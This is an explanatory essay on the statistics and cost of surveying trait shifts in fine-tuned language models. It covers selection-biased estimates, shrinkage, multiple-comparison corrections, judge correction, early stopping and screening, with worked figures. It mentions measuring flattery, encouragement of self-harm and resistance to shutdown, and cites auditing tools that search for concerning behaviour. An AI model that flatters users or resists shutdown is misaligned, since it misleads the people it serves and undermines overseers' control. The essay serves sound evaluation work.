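If the true shift is 2 points, the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction is 0.3% and the power is 12.6%, so about 2.3% of significant results would show flattery falling when it has risen. Significant estimates average 6.1 points, an exaggeration ratio of 3.1.

| True shift | Power at 0.05 | Wrong sign, if significant | Average size of a significant estimate | Same, after Bonferroni |
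|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 13% | 5.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 points | 13% | 2.3% | 6.1 points | 10.1 points |
| 5 points | 52% | under 0.01% | 6.9 points | 10.4 points |
| 7 points | 80% | under 0.01% | 7.9 points | 10.7 points |

The significant estimates average between 6 and 8 points whether the true shift is 1 point or 7, so a reader can infer little about the true shift from their size. The Bonferroni correction reduces sign errors for a 2-point shift from 2.3% to 0.2%, but it raises the exaggeration ratio from 3.1 to 5.1.

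According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%. In their main example, a study of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-percentage-point difference had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. But earlier research on the sex ratio had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

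These calculations depend on the assumed true effect, which must come from outside the study. If a researcher assumed the true difference was the observed 8 points, the study would appear to have a respectable 68% power. Gelman and Carlin also advise against using the smallest effect that would matter, because real effects may be smaller still. A developer who assumed an effect of 5 points on that basis would calculate an exaggeration ratio of 1.4, but if most side effects were nearer 2 points, the ratio would be nearer 3.

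Critics doubt that the two measures are very useful in practice. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and correcting the estimate for selection rather than reporting how exaggerated it might be. A sceptic can also make any finding look unreliable by assuming a small enough true effect. Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, says he would not typically use the measures himself because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. This surprised Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, because the 2014 article recommends such calculations before and after data collection. The measures are still a useful warning for a developer who publishes a list of significant traits.

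### Intervals for traits that passed a test

Selection also affects confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true shift in 95% of all surveys, but that rate does not hold among only the surveys in which the trait is significant. If the true shift is 2 points, the interval contains it in 78% of results that pass the 0.05 threshold and in none that pass the Bonferroni threshold, because an estimate above 9.4 points has an interval that starts above 4.5.

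In the survey with 30 shifts of 7 points, the uncorrected list at the 0.05 threshold contains about 24 shifted traits and 13.5 null traits. A trait is listed only if its interval excludes zero, so the interval for every listed null trait misses the true value, which is zero. About 38% of all the reported intervals miss the true value.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a correction in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (2005). It controls the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. If the developer reports R of m traits and accepts a rate of q, each interval needs the confidence level

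1 − (R / m) × q.

When about 38 of 300 traits are reported and q = 0.05, the confidence level is 99.4% and each interval extends 6.8 points to either side instead of 4.9. About 5% of the reported intervals miss the true shift. For a list of 12 traits from the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the confidence level is 99.8% and the intervals extend 7.7 points to either side. Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg method still controls the false discovery rate when discoveries with the wrong sign count as false, so a developer can report the direction of each shift.

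Bonferroni intervals, which extend 9.4 points, also remain valid after selection. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that intervals that all hold at once also hold for any subset, but that requiring this is stricter than requiring the selected intervals to be right on average.

*Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* questions whether it makes sense to extend false discovery rate control to confidence intervals. One weakness is that the correction widens the interval without moving its centre. If flattery has risen by 2 points but the survey measures a rise of 10, the corrected interval runs from 2.3 to 17.7. It still excludes the true value, and most of it lies above any plausible shift.

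### Estimating all the shifts together

A developer can instead pull the estimates themselves toward zero, by an amount that depends on how much the traits seem to have shifted overall. This requires treating the 300 true shifts as draws from one distribution. Suppose that distribution is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of v points. The best estimate of a trait's true shift is then

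shrunken estimate = v² / (v² + s²) × observed shift.

If v is 2 points and the standard error s is 2.5, the multiplier is 4 / (4 + 6.25), or 0.39. The observed flattery shift of 6 points becomes 2.3 points.

The developer can estimate v from the survey. The variance of the observed shifts is about v² + s², because each one combines a true shift with an error. If the 300 observed shifts have a variance of 10.25, subtracting the 6.25 due to error leaves 4, so v is 2. With 300 independent errors, this estimate is fairly good, and the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.3 to 0.5. Statisticians call the method *empirical Bayes*, because it estimates the prior distribution from the data. A fully Bayesian version, also known as a hierarchical or multilevel model, also accounts for the uncertainty about v.

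Under these assumptions, selection no longer exaggerates the shrunken estimates on average. About 38 of the 300 traits would pass the 0.05 threshold, with observed shifts averaging 6.3 points in size. Their true shifts would average 2.5 points in the observed direction, and so would their shrunken estimates. Across all 300 traits, shrinkage also reduces the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.6. But it underestimates the largest shifts. A true shift of 8 points would have an average estimate of 3.1.

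Shrinkage also makes it harder to distinguish a trait's shift from zero. The 95% interval for flattery runs from −0.7 to 5.4 points, and it would exclude zero only if the observed shift were above 7.8 points. This threshold depends on v, the spread of the true shifts, and not on the number of traits as the Bonferroni threshold does. If v were 5 points, the threshold would be 5.5 points, and if v were 1 point, it would be 13.2.

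Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) tested this idea in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, a preprint of a 2012 article, using a well-known set of eight experiments. Each experiment measured the effect of coaching on exam scores in one school, with standard errors between 9 and 18 points. The authors simulated true effects with a standard deviation of 5 points and compared every pair of schools. With ordinary intervals, 7% of comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With a multilevel model, these figures were 0.5% and 89%.

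Gelman and colleagues did not correct the ordinary intervals for multiple comparisons, so their simulation does not compare shrinkage with Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. They also drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as their statistical model assumes, so the simulation cannot show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

### Many unchanged traits and a few large shifts

Suppose the true shifts of the 30 shifted traits in the running example vary around zero with a standard deviation of 7 points. The true shifts of all 300 traits then have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 49), or 2.2 points, close to the previous value of 2. A developer who assumed a single normal distribution would multiply every observed shift by 0.44.

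That is too little shrinkage for small observed shifts, which are mostly noise, and too much for large ones, which are almost all real. The next table compares this shrinkage with a calculation that uses the correct mixture of null and shifted traits.

| Observed shift | Estimate from one normal distribution | Estimate from the mixture | Chance that the trait is null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1.8 | 0.4 | 90% |
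| 6 points | 2.6 | 1.7 | 68% |
| 8 points | 3.5 | 5.5 | 22% |
| 10 points | 4.4 | 8.7 | 2% |
| 15 points | 6.6 | 13.3 | under 0.1% |

A developer doesn't know the right mixture in advance. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, shows how to estimate it with a method called adaptive shrinkage, which is available in the free software package ashr. The method models the true effects as a mixture of a spike at exactly zero and many normal distributions centred on zero, with fixed spreads from very small to very large. It then finds the mixture weights that best fit the observed effects. A penalty favours a large weight on the spike, so that the method doesn't underestimate how many effects are null.

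The main assumption is that effects become steadily rarer as they get larger. This is plausible for the side effects of training, but not for a survey that includes the traits the training was meant to change. Suppose a survey covers 300 null traits, and a developer adds 20 warmth traits that each rise by 30 points. With a single normal distribution, those 20 traits alone would raise the multiplier to 0.9, so the estimates for the null traits would hardly shrink. Adaptive shrinkage would work better, but it would be best to analyse the two groups separately.

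Stephens also proposes the *local false sign rate*, the probability of being wrong about an effect's direction if forced to call it positive or negative. He prefers it to the local false discovery rate, the probability that an effect is exactly zero, because it depends less on whether effects are exactly zero or just very small, which is hard to tell from data. Suppose the 270 null traits had shifted by around a tenth of a point. The survey results would be almost the same, but for a trait observed at 6 points, the local false discovery rate would drop from 68% to zero, since no trait would be exactly null. The local false sign rate would drop from 68% to about 31%, which is still far too high to claim that the trait had risen.

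Adaptive shrinkage uses each trait's observed shift and standard error, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg method uses only the p-value. For example, a 6-point shift in flattery with a standard error of 2.5 and a 1.2-point shift in another trait with a standard error of 0.5 both have a p-value of 0.016. If true shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that the observed shift has the wrong sign is 7% for flattery and 1% for the other trait, which is measured more precisely.

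Correlated errors are harder to handle, and Stephens lists the assumption of independence among the main limitations. If every pair of errors in the survey had a correlation of 0.5, their shared part would move all the traits together by about 1.8 points, which a developer could mistake for a real general change. The remaining errors would also vary less than expected. With a true v² of 4, the observed shifts would have a variance of only about 7.1 around their own average. Subtracting 6.25 would give an estimate of only 0.9 for v², and the developer would shrink the trait estimates far too much. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) develops a version of empirical Bayes for correlated errors.

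### Pooling variance estimates across traits

Estimating the traits together also helps when there are few training runs. Three runs give a very poor estimate of how much a single trait varies between runs, which is why the t threshold is so high. But the estimates for all 300 traits can be combined to estimate the typical variance.

Gene researchers face a similar problem with thousands of genes and a few samples. In 2004 the statistician Gordon Smyth published what became the standard solution, which replaces each gene's variance with a weighted average of its own and a common value:

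moderated variance = (d₀ × common variance + d × own variance) / (d₀ + d).

Here d is the number of runs minus one, and d₀ is the weight given to the common value, expressed as an equivalent number of additional runs. d₀ is larger when the variances are more similar across traits. The test uses the t distribution with d₀ + d degrees of freedom instead of d.

Suppose the common variance is 13, as in the earlier example with three runs, and d₀ is 10. A trait that happens to shift by 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 points in the three runs has a variance of only 0.01, so its ordinary t statistic is 52 and it passes the 0.05 threshold. Its moderated variance is 10.8, which gives a t statistic of 1.6, below the new threshold of 2.2.

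For traits with typical variation, the test becomes much more powerful:

| Weight of the common variance | Shift needed at 0.05, one trait | Shift needed after Bonferroni, 300 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each trait on its own) | 9.0 points | 161 points |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Very large (all traits share one variance) | 4.1 points | 7.9 points |

The developer has to assume that the traits' variances come from one distribution, which is doubtful when some traits almost never appear and others vary widely. If the true standard deviation of a trait's shifts between runs were 10 points and the developer used the shared value of 3.6, that trait would give a false alarm 48% of the time. Pooling common and rare traits separately would reduce this risk.

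The 300 traits also come from the same three models, so they do not provide 300 independent estimates of the variance. If the three runs are unusually alike by chance, the estimated variances of many related traits will all be too small. Pooling variances also does not correct the average shift if one of the runs is unusual.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Researchers used hierarchical models to compare machine-learning systems before chatbots became common. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) analysed two classifiers' results on many data sets jointly. They report smaller estimation errors than when each data set is averaged separately. Their method also gives the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent. In a trait survey, each trait would take the place of a data set,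 and a shift within the margin would count as practical equivalence.

Evaluations of language models more often use hierarchical models to handle repeated measurements. For *LearnLM* (2024), a version of Google's Gemini for education, the same people tested and rated each system several times. The researchers used hierarchical regressions to avoid treating these ratings as independent. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results.

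A hierarchical statistical model does not necessarily shrink the comparisons of interest. Mandujano Reyes treated questions as random draws but gave each of his six language models a separate, unshrunken average, so he still needed to correct for multiple comparisons. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed at the 0.05 level and 3 after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. With the hierarchical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. To shrink the shifts in a trait survey, the developer has to treat the shifts themselves as draws from a distribution.

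The same applies to *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian analysis of each question's outcomes and advises researchers to claim a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. For two independent 95% intervals of equal width, this means requiring a p-value below about 0.006. That threshold is stricter than 0.05 but doesn't adapt to the number of comparisons, so testing 270 null traits would still produce about 1.5 false discoveries on average.

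### Whether to correct at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers need not adjust for multiple comparisons. He thought such adjustments rest on the assumption that chance explains everything in the data, which he considered a poor starting point for studying nature. He also argued that they cause researchers to miss real associations, and that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

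This is a reasonable position if the developer publishes all 300 results with their intervals, and readers know that about 15 would be significant even if nothing had changed. It is much weaker if the developer lists only the significant traits, because most of them can be false positives when the real shifts are small.

Gelman and colleagues agree with Rothman that the usual corrections are a mistake, but they don't think raw estimates are good enough. They argue that effects in social science are almost never exactly zero, so controlling false alarms about zero effects addresses the wrong problem. They prefer to estimate the effects together in a multilevel model, where shrinkage makes the comparisons more cautious. They quote Greenland and Robins, who in 1991 called multiple comparisons an "opportunity to improve our estimates". When true differences are large, a multilevel model can also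 allow more claims than a correction does. In their comparison of US states' mathematics scores, it left fewer pairs of states undecided than a false discovery rate correction.

They also acknowledge that simple shrinkage suits repeated estimates of the same thing, such as one programme's effect at eight sites, and that outcomes from very different domains need a more elaborate model. This matters for trait surveys, which may cover traits as different as flattery, humour and a willingness to encourage self-harm. They also accept that effects of exactly zero can make sense in genetics, where most genes may be unaffected. Fine-tuning is probably an intermediate case, with small shifts in many traits and large ones in a few.

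The main frequentist reply is that shrinkage has no guarantee when the assumed distribution is wrong. In the example with 270 null traits and 30 shifts of varying size, assuming a single normal distribution gives intervals that exclude zero for about ten of the shifted traits. Only about a quarter of those intervals contain the true shift, because the estimates have shrunk too far. Coverage across all 300 intervals is still about 95%, because most of them are for null traits. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't depend on the sizes of the real shifts, although it gives no information about how large the reported shifts are.

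The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Efron, Storey and Tibshirani (2001), in *Microarrays Empirical Bayes Methods, and False Discovery Rates*, found that empirical Bayes and the Benjamini–Hochberg method are closely related and can be used together. Arawjo chose a frequentist approach for evalstats, although one of its recommended intervals is Bayesian. He considers the choice between the two approaches less important than the risk of reporting no uncertainty at all.

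A trait survey can sensibly use a false discovery rate correction to choose which traits to list, and report a shrunken estimate from a mixture model beside each raw one. If the two estimates differ greatly, as they would for flattery, the raw shift is an unreliable estimate of the change, and testing on fresh prompts can provide one free of selection bias. Dangerous traits need separate treatment, because a developer who shrinks a real rise in self-harm encouragement toward the changes in 299 mostly harmless traits may dismiss it as noise.

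## What a large survey costs and how to spend less

Detecting a 2-point shift on each of 300 traits with a Bonferroni correction takes about 3,320 prompts per trait. AI companies charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input), so a developer can estimate the bill before starting.

### The cost formula

cost = traits × prompts × responses per prompt × models × (price of a response + price of a judgement) + cost of training runs.

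Surveying two models with one response per prompt takes 300 × 3,320 × 2 = 1,992,000 responses and as many judge calls. Suppose input tokens cost $2 per million and output tokens cost $10 per million. A response with 100 input tokens and 500 output tokens then costs $0.0052, and a judgement with 800 input tokens and 50 output tokens costs $0.0021. Together they cost $0.0073, so the whole survey costs about $14,500.

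*TraceBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on time-series data, lists the prices it used for four models. The table uses these prices to estimate the survey's cost, assuming the tested models and the judge all cost the same.

| Price per million tokens, input / output | 100 prompts per trait | 3,320 prompts per trait |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 / $1.20 (MiniMax M2.7) | $56 | $1,900 |
| $2 / $10 (example) | $440 | $14,500 |
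| $2 / $12 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $500 | $16,700 |
| $5 / $25 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $1,100 | $36,400 |
| $5 / $30 (GPT-5.5) | $1,260 | $41,800 |

The developer can choose a cheaper judge but not a cheaper model to test, and the tested models account for 71% of the cost in the $2 / $10 example.

The cost of a survey depends as much on the number of tokens as on the price per token. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each score, the example survey costs $24,500 instead of $14,500. Capping responses at 112 tokens, as Pope and colleagues did partly to save money, would reduce the cost to about $5,300. But a short cap cuts off any behaviour that would appear late in a response, such as a warning in the last paragraph.

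The formula leaves out the cost of writing the prompts. Having a model write 996,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would add only about $1,000, but it's harder to get that many prompts that aren't variants of the same few scenarios.

### What published audits cost

Pope and colleagues report API costs of $0.077 to $0.101 for each difference they proposed and tested, or about $0.09 on average. Based on their token counts for reasoning distillation on Persona prompts, 120 calls to a cheap judge cost about one cent per hypothesis. Most of the rest went to GPT-5, which cost about four cents to write each hypothesis and two and a half cents to summarise earlier ones.

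These figures exclude the cost of generating the responses, which the researchers did on their own hardware. At $10 per million output tokens, 120 responses of 112 tokens would add $0.13. The price is also low because 120 responses can detect only fairly large shifts. Detecting 2-point shifts takes 6,640 responses per trait, which cost about $48 including judging.

Multi-turn audits cost far more per observation. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) puts an audit of about 24 turns with Claude Sonnet 4 at around $1. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on coding, web and customer-service tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Those runs measured capabilities rather than traits, but the billing works the same way.

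*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calculates from the same leaderboard that testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running one software benchmark with longer tasks once cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive.

Falling token prices may not make large surveys cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance is falling while the overall cost of benchmarking is rising. The average cost of running one popular coding benchmark stayed roughly constant, but the cost for some models rose to thousands of dollars.

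### Why long conversations are expensive

A model reads the whole conversation again before each reply, so the input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The auditor model, which plays the user, has to read it again as well. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of the documentation for the auditing tool Petri, notes that the auditor typically uses the most tokens. It names the maximum number of turns, 30 by default, as one of the two main ways to control cost. (The other is compacting the auditor's history.)

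With prompt caching, companies charge less for input they have recently processed and stored, often a tenth of the normal price. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check benchmark tasks for faults, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task. A typical check read between 100,000 and 600,000 cached tokens, which cost $0.05 to $0.30 instead of the full price of $0.50 to $3.00.

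The next table shows the cost of a conversation at $2 and $10 per million tokens, assuming 100 tokens from the auditor and 500 from the tested model in each turn. Real audits will cost more, because the auditor's long instructions and reasoning also use tokens.

| Turns | Without caching | With caching | 300 traits, 100 conversations each, two models, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $0.36 | $0.16 | $9,900 |
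| 30 | $1.27 | $0.38 | $23,100 |

The same 60,000 observations cost $440 with single prompts. A survey with enough power to detect 2-point shifts would cost about $330,000 at $0.16 per conversation.

This is why multi-turn audits cover few behaviours or give each one few conversations. Gupta and colleagues used 19,200 conversations of 1 to 15 turns in their Bloom release to cover four behaviours on 16 models. With the same number of conversations per behaviour and model, covering 300 traits on two models would take 180,000. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) took the other approach and tried 111 scenario instructions on each of 14 models, which is enough to find examples of many behaviours but not to measure small differences in each.

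Paying for many audits can also yield less information than expected when their scores are correlated. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering training data, running 1,500 audits on the original GPT-4.1 and on each fine-tuned version. The average score for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 2.91 with the paper's own filter, 2.95 with no filter and 3.04 after removing half the data at random. Each set of 1,500 audits covered 15 kinds of failure with 100 scenarios each, and scores within a kind were similar. If the intraclass correlation were only 0.05, the 1,500 audits would provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. The paper claims an advantage only over random removal, not over no filtering. Each fine-tuned version also came from a single training run.

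A cheaper tool can reduce costs somewhat. The package page for SimpleAudit, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, claims token costs about 1.7 times lower than Petri's in matched tests, though this is the project's own figure. SimpleAudit fixes the scenarios, auditor and judge in advance to make results comparable, which suits repeated measurement better than a search for unknown behaviours.

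### Paying for more training runs

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* reports that an average fine-tuning run costs $120. At that price, retraining a model costs less than surveying it. Scoring one more model on 300 traits costs about $220 with 100 prompts per trait and $7,300 with 3,320.

A developer who wants to know the training procedure's average effect can therefore gain a lot by spending less on prompts and more on training runs. The table assumes that the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, that all runs answer the same prompts, and that the developer collects new responses from the original model for each run.

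| Training runs | Prompts per trait | Total cost at $120 per run | Standard error for one model | Standard error for the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,320 | $14,700 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 300 | $14,300 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The ten-run design is much better for a claim about the procedure, though much worse for one about any single model. If each run used different prompts, the standard error for the procedure would fall further, to about 1.1, because the variation between prompts would also average out. The design also depends on cheap training. At $10,000 per run, it would cost $113,000, and the developer might reasonably settle for a claim about the one finished model.

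Reusing one set of responses from the original model for all ten comparisons would cut the number of surveyed models from 20 to 11. But chance errors in those responses would then affect every comparison instead of averaging out over the runs.

### Scoring one response on many traits

Using each response more than once saves the most. Petri's judge, for example, scores a transcript on more than 35 dimensions in a single pass.

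If the developer writes 3,320 general prompts instead of 3,320 for each trait, two models produce only 6,640 responses, which cost $35. Judging each response on all 300 traits in separate calls still costs $4,200. Scoring 30 traits per call reduces the judging cost to about $525, if each additional trait adds 50 tokens of description and 10 tokens of output. The total falls from $14,500 to $560.

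But a prompt about tax law gives a model little opportunity to flatter anyone. If a trait can appear on only one prompt in five, and the paired difference is zero on the rest, the developer needs five times as many prompts to get 3,320 useful ones, and the survey costs $2,800. Sharing stops saving money when a trait can appear on fewer than about one prompt in 26. It therefore works well for general habits such as warmth, hedging or formality, but badly for traits such as resistance to shutdown, which appear only in particular situations.

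Judging many traits at once may also make the scores less accurate. A judge that has just rated a response as warm may then rate it as more flattering. Meridian Labs recommends using the strongest available judge for this task, because a weaker one can add enough noise to hide real differences between models. Scoring several traits on the same responses also correlates their errors, so a permutation test that keeps each response's scores together is better than a Bonferroni correction.

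### Correcting a cheap judge with a better one

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human scores to correct many scores from an automated judge, and it also works when both raters are automated. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) applies it to any pair of raters in which one is cheaper and less accurate than the other, such as a small and a large model.

Arawjo gives a formula for how much the cheap scores contribute. If the cheap judge scores n prompts and the strong one scores m of them, the result is about as precise as

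m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/n))

prompts scored by the strong judge alone. Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the two judges' scores. In his simulations with human labels, a ρ² of 0.4 made the labels worth about 1.5 times their number, and 0.6 about 2.3 times. Below 0.2 he considers the cheap judge not worth using.

In a comparison of two models, ρ has to be the correlation between the judges' paired differences. This can be lower than the correlation between their scores for single responses, because the judges may agree that some prompts draw out more flattery but disagree about which model flattered more.

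Suppose a judgement costs $0.0055 from the strong judge, at GPT-5.5's prices, and $0.0003 from the cheap judge, at MiniMax M2.7's. With shared responses and one trait per call, using only the strong judge on 3,320 prompts costs about $11,000. If ρ² is 0.6, the developer can get the same precision for about $7,300, a third less, by having the cheap judge score 9,000 prompts and the strong judge score 1,700 of them.

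The saving depends on both the correlation and the cost of responses:

| ρ² | Saving with shared responses | Saving with separate responses for each trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 14% | none |
| 0.6 | 33% | none |
| 0.8 | 56% | 7% |

With separate responses, the method saves almost nothing because a new response costs about as much as a strong judgement. The correction is most valuable when the better score costs far more than the response, as with human raters.

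The strong judge's subset has to be random and include both models' responses to each chosen prompt. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the cheap judge's instructions after looking at its errors on that subset, because the correction would then underestimate the remaining error. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* replaces the simple random subset with one that includes more of the inputs the cheap judge is likely to get wrong. This helps only if the cheap judge's errors are larger on some inputs than on others and the developer can predict which.

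*Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers an alternative for yes-or-no judgements. Researchers use a small labelled set to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates, then build both into the test. To compare two models, they would have to estimate the rates separately for each, since training may have changed which kinds of response the judge gets wrong.

All these methods correct the cheap judge's scores only towards those of the better rater. If the better rater is also an automated judge and both rate long responses too highly, the corrected result keeps that bias.

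### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

A developer who watches results arrive will want to stop paying once a shift is obvious. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that people routinely stop paid evaluations early, because of interim results or an exhausted budget, and that this makes ordinary statistical tests invalid.

E-values solve this problem because they remain valid however the developer decides when to stop. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a running version called an e-process, which the developer can check after every response. If a trait is null, the probability that its e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With a Bonferroni correction over 300 traits, that threshold is 6,000.

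Suppose the developer stakes half the starting money on a rise of 2 points and half on a fall of 2 points, and the paired differences are normal with a known standard deviation of 25. A trait that has risen by 7 points reaches the threshold after about 490 prompts on average, compared with the planned 3,320. A trait that has risen by 2 points takes about 2,900 on average. If the developer stops at 3,320, the power for that trait is about 69% instead of 80%, because the test allows the developer to look at the results at any time.

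The saving across the whole survey is small, because 270 of the 300 traits are null and almost never reach the threshold. Even if testing stopped after a single prompt for all 30 shifted traits, the developer would save only 10% of the data. To save more, the developer needs a rule for giving up on traits that appear not to have shifted. Giving up early can't produce a false discovery, but it can miss a real shift.

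Early stopping is also easy to get wrong. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the simple version of its method does not generally have the stated error rate. Testing variants of one scenario also causes problems, because the betting method assumes that earlier results don't already reveal the next one. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles related observations by betting once on the average of each independent group. In a trait survey, the developer would place one bet per scenario instead of one per prompt.

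*EarlyEval* instead saves money within each conversation by predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will complete its task, then ending the attempt early. In tests on three benchmarks, success rates and rankings stayed close to the originals for agents the predictor was not trained on. This method is riskier in a search for side effects, because a predictor trained on ordinary models may not predict a behaviour that appears only in the fine-tuned model and only near the end of a conversation.

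### Screening first and confirming later

Running the survey in two stages is a simple way to drop null traits early. The developer screens all 300 traits with a lenient threshold, then uses fresh prompts and a strict threshold to test the traits that passed. The multiple-comparisons correction has to cover only the traits tested on the fresh prompts, as with traits proposed from the models' outputs.

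Suppose the screen uses 1,000 prompts per trait and keeps every trait with a p-value below 0.10. A 2-point shift has an 81% chance of passing, so about 24 of the 30 shifted traits pass, along with about 27 of the 270 unshifted traits. Testing each of these 51 traits with a Bonferroni correction and 80% power takes about 2,700 new prompts. The total is about 438,000 prompts, 44% of the 996,000 needed without the screen, and the cost falls from $14,500 to $6,400.

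The price is power. A shifted trait has to pass both stages, which happens 0.81 × 0.80, or 65%, of the time. A single-stage survey with only 65% power would itself be cheaper, at about 2,690 prompts per trait, so the fair saving is 46% rather than 56%. The developer can also keep the full 80% power by making both stages larger:

| Screen, at the 10% level | 2-point shifts that pass the screen | Fresh prompts per survivor | Cost | Overall power |
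|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $14,500 | 80% |
| 200 prompts | 31% | 2,550 | $2,200 | 24% |
| 1,000 prompts | 81% | 2,700 | $6,400 | 65% |
| 1,340 prompts | 90% | 3,210 | $8,400 | 80% |

A screen of 200 prompts misses about 70% of true 2-point shifts, and the second stage cannot recover them however much data it collects. A screen of this size would be adequate if the developer cared only about large changes, since 99% of 7-point shifts would pass. The screen therefore has to be large enough to detect the smallest shift that matters, just like a single-stage survey, although it can use a more lenient threshold.

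Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure how common they are. *AuditBench* (2026) screens transcripts instead of traits. A cheap auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, held about 318 conversations with each model, and an investigating agent then read more closely the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. This is an inexpensive way to find examples, but the 50 transcripts can't be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, because they were selected for being the most extreme.

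A developer could combine these savings by screening all 300 traits on 1,000 shared prompts, with 30 traits per judge call, for about $170. Confirming the 51 traits that pass, on prompts written for each trait, would cost another $2,000. The total is about 15% of the original price, and power is still 65% if the shared prompts give every trait a chance to appear. Traits that appear only in special situations would rarely pass this screen, so the developer would have to send them straight to the second stage, where 20 more traits would add about $800.
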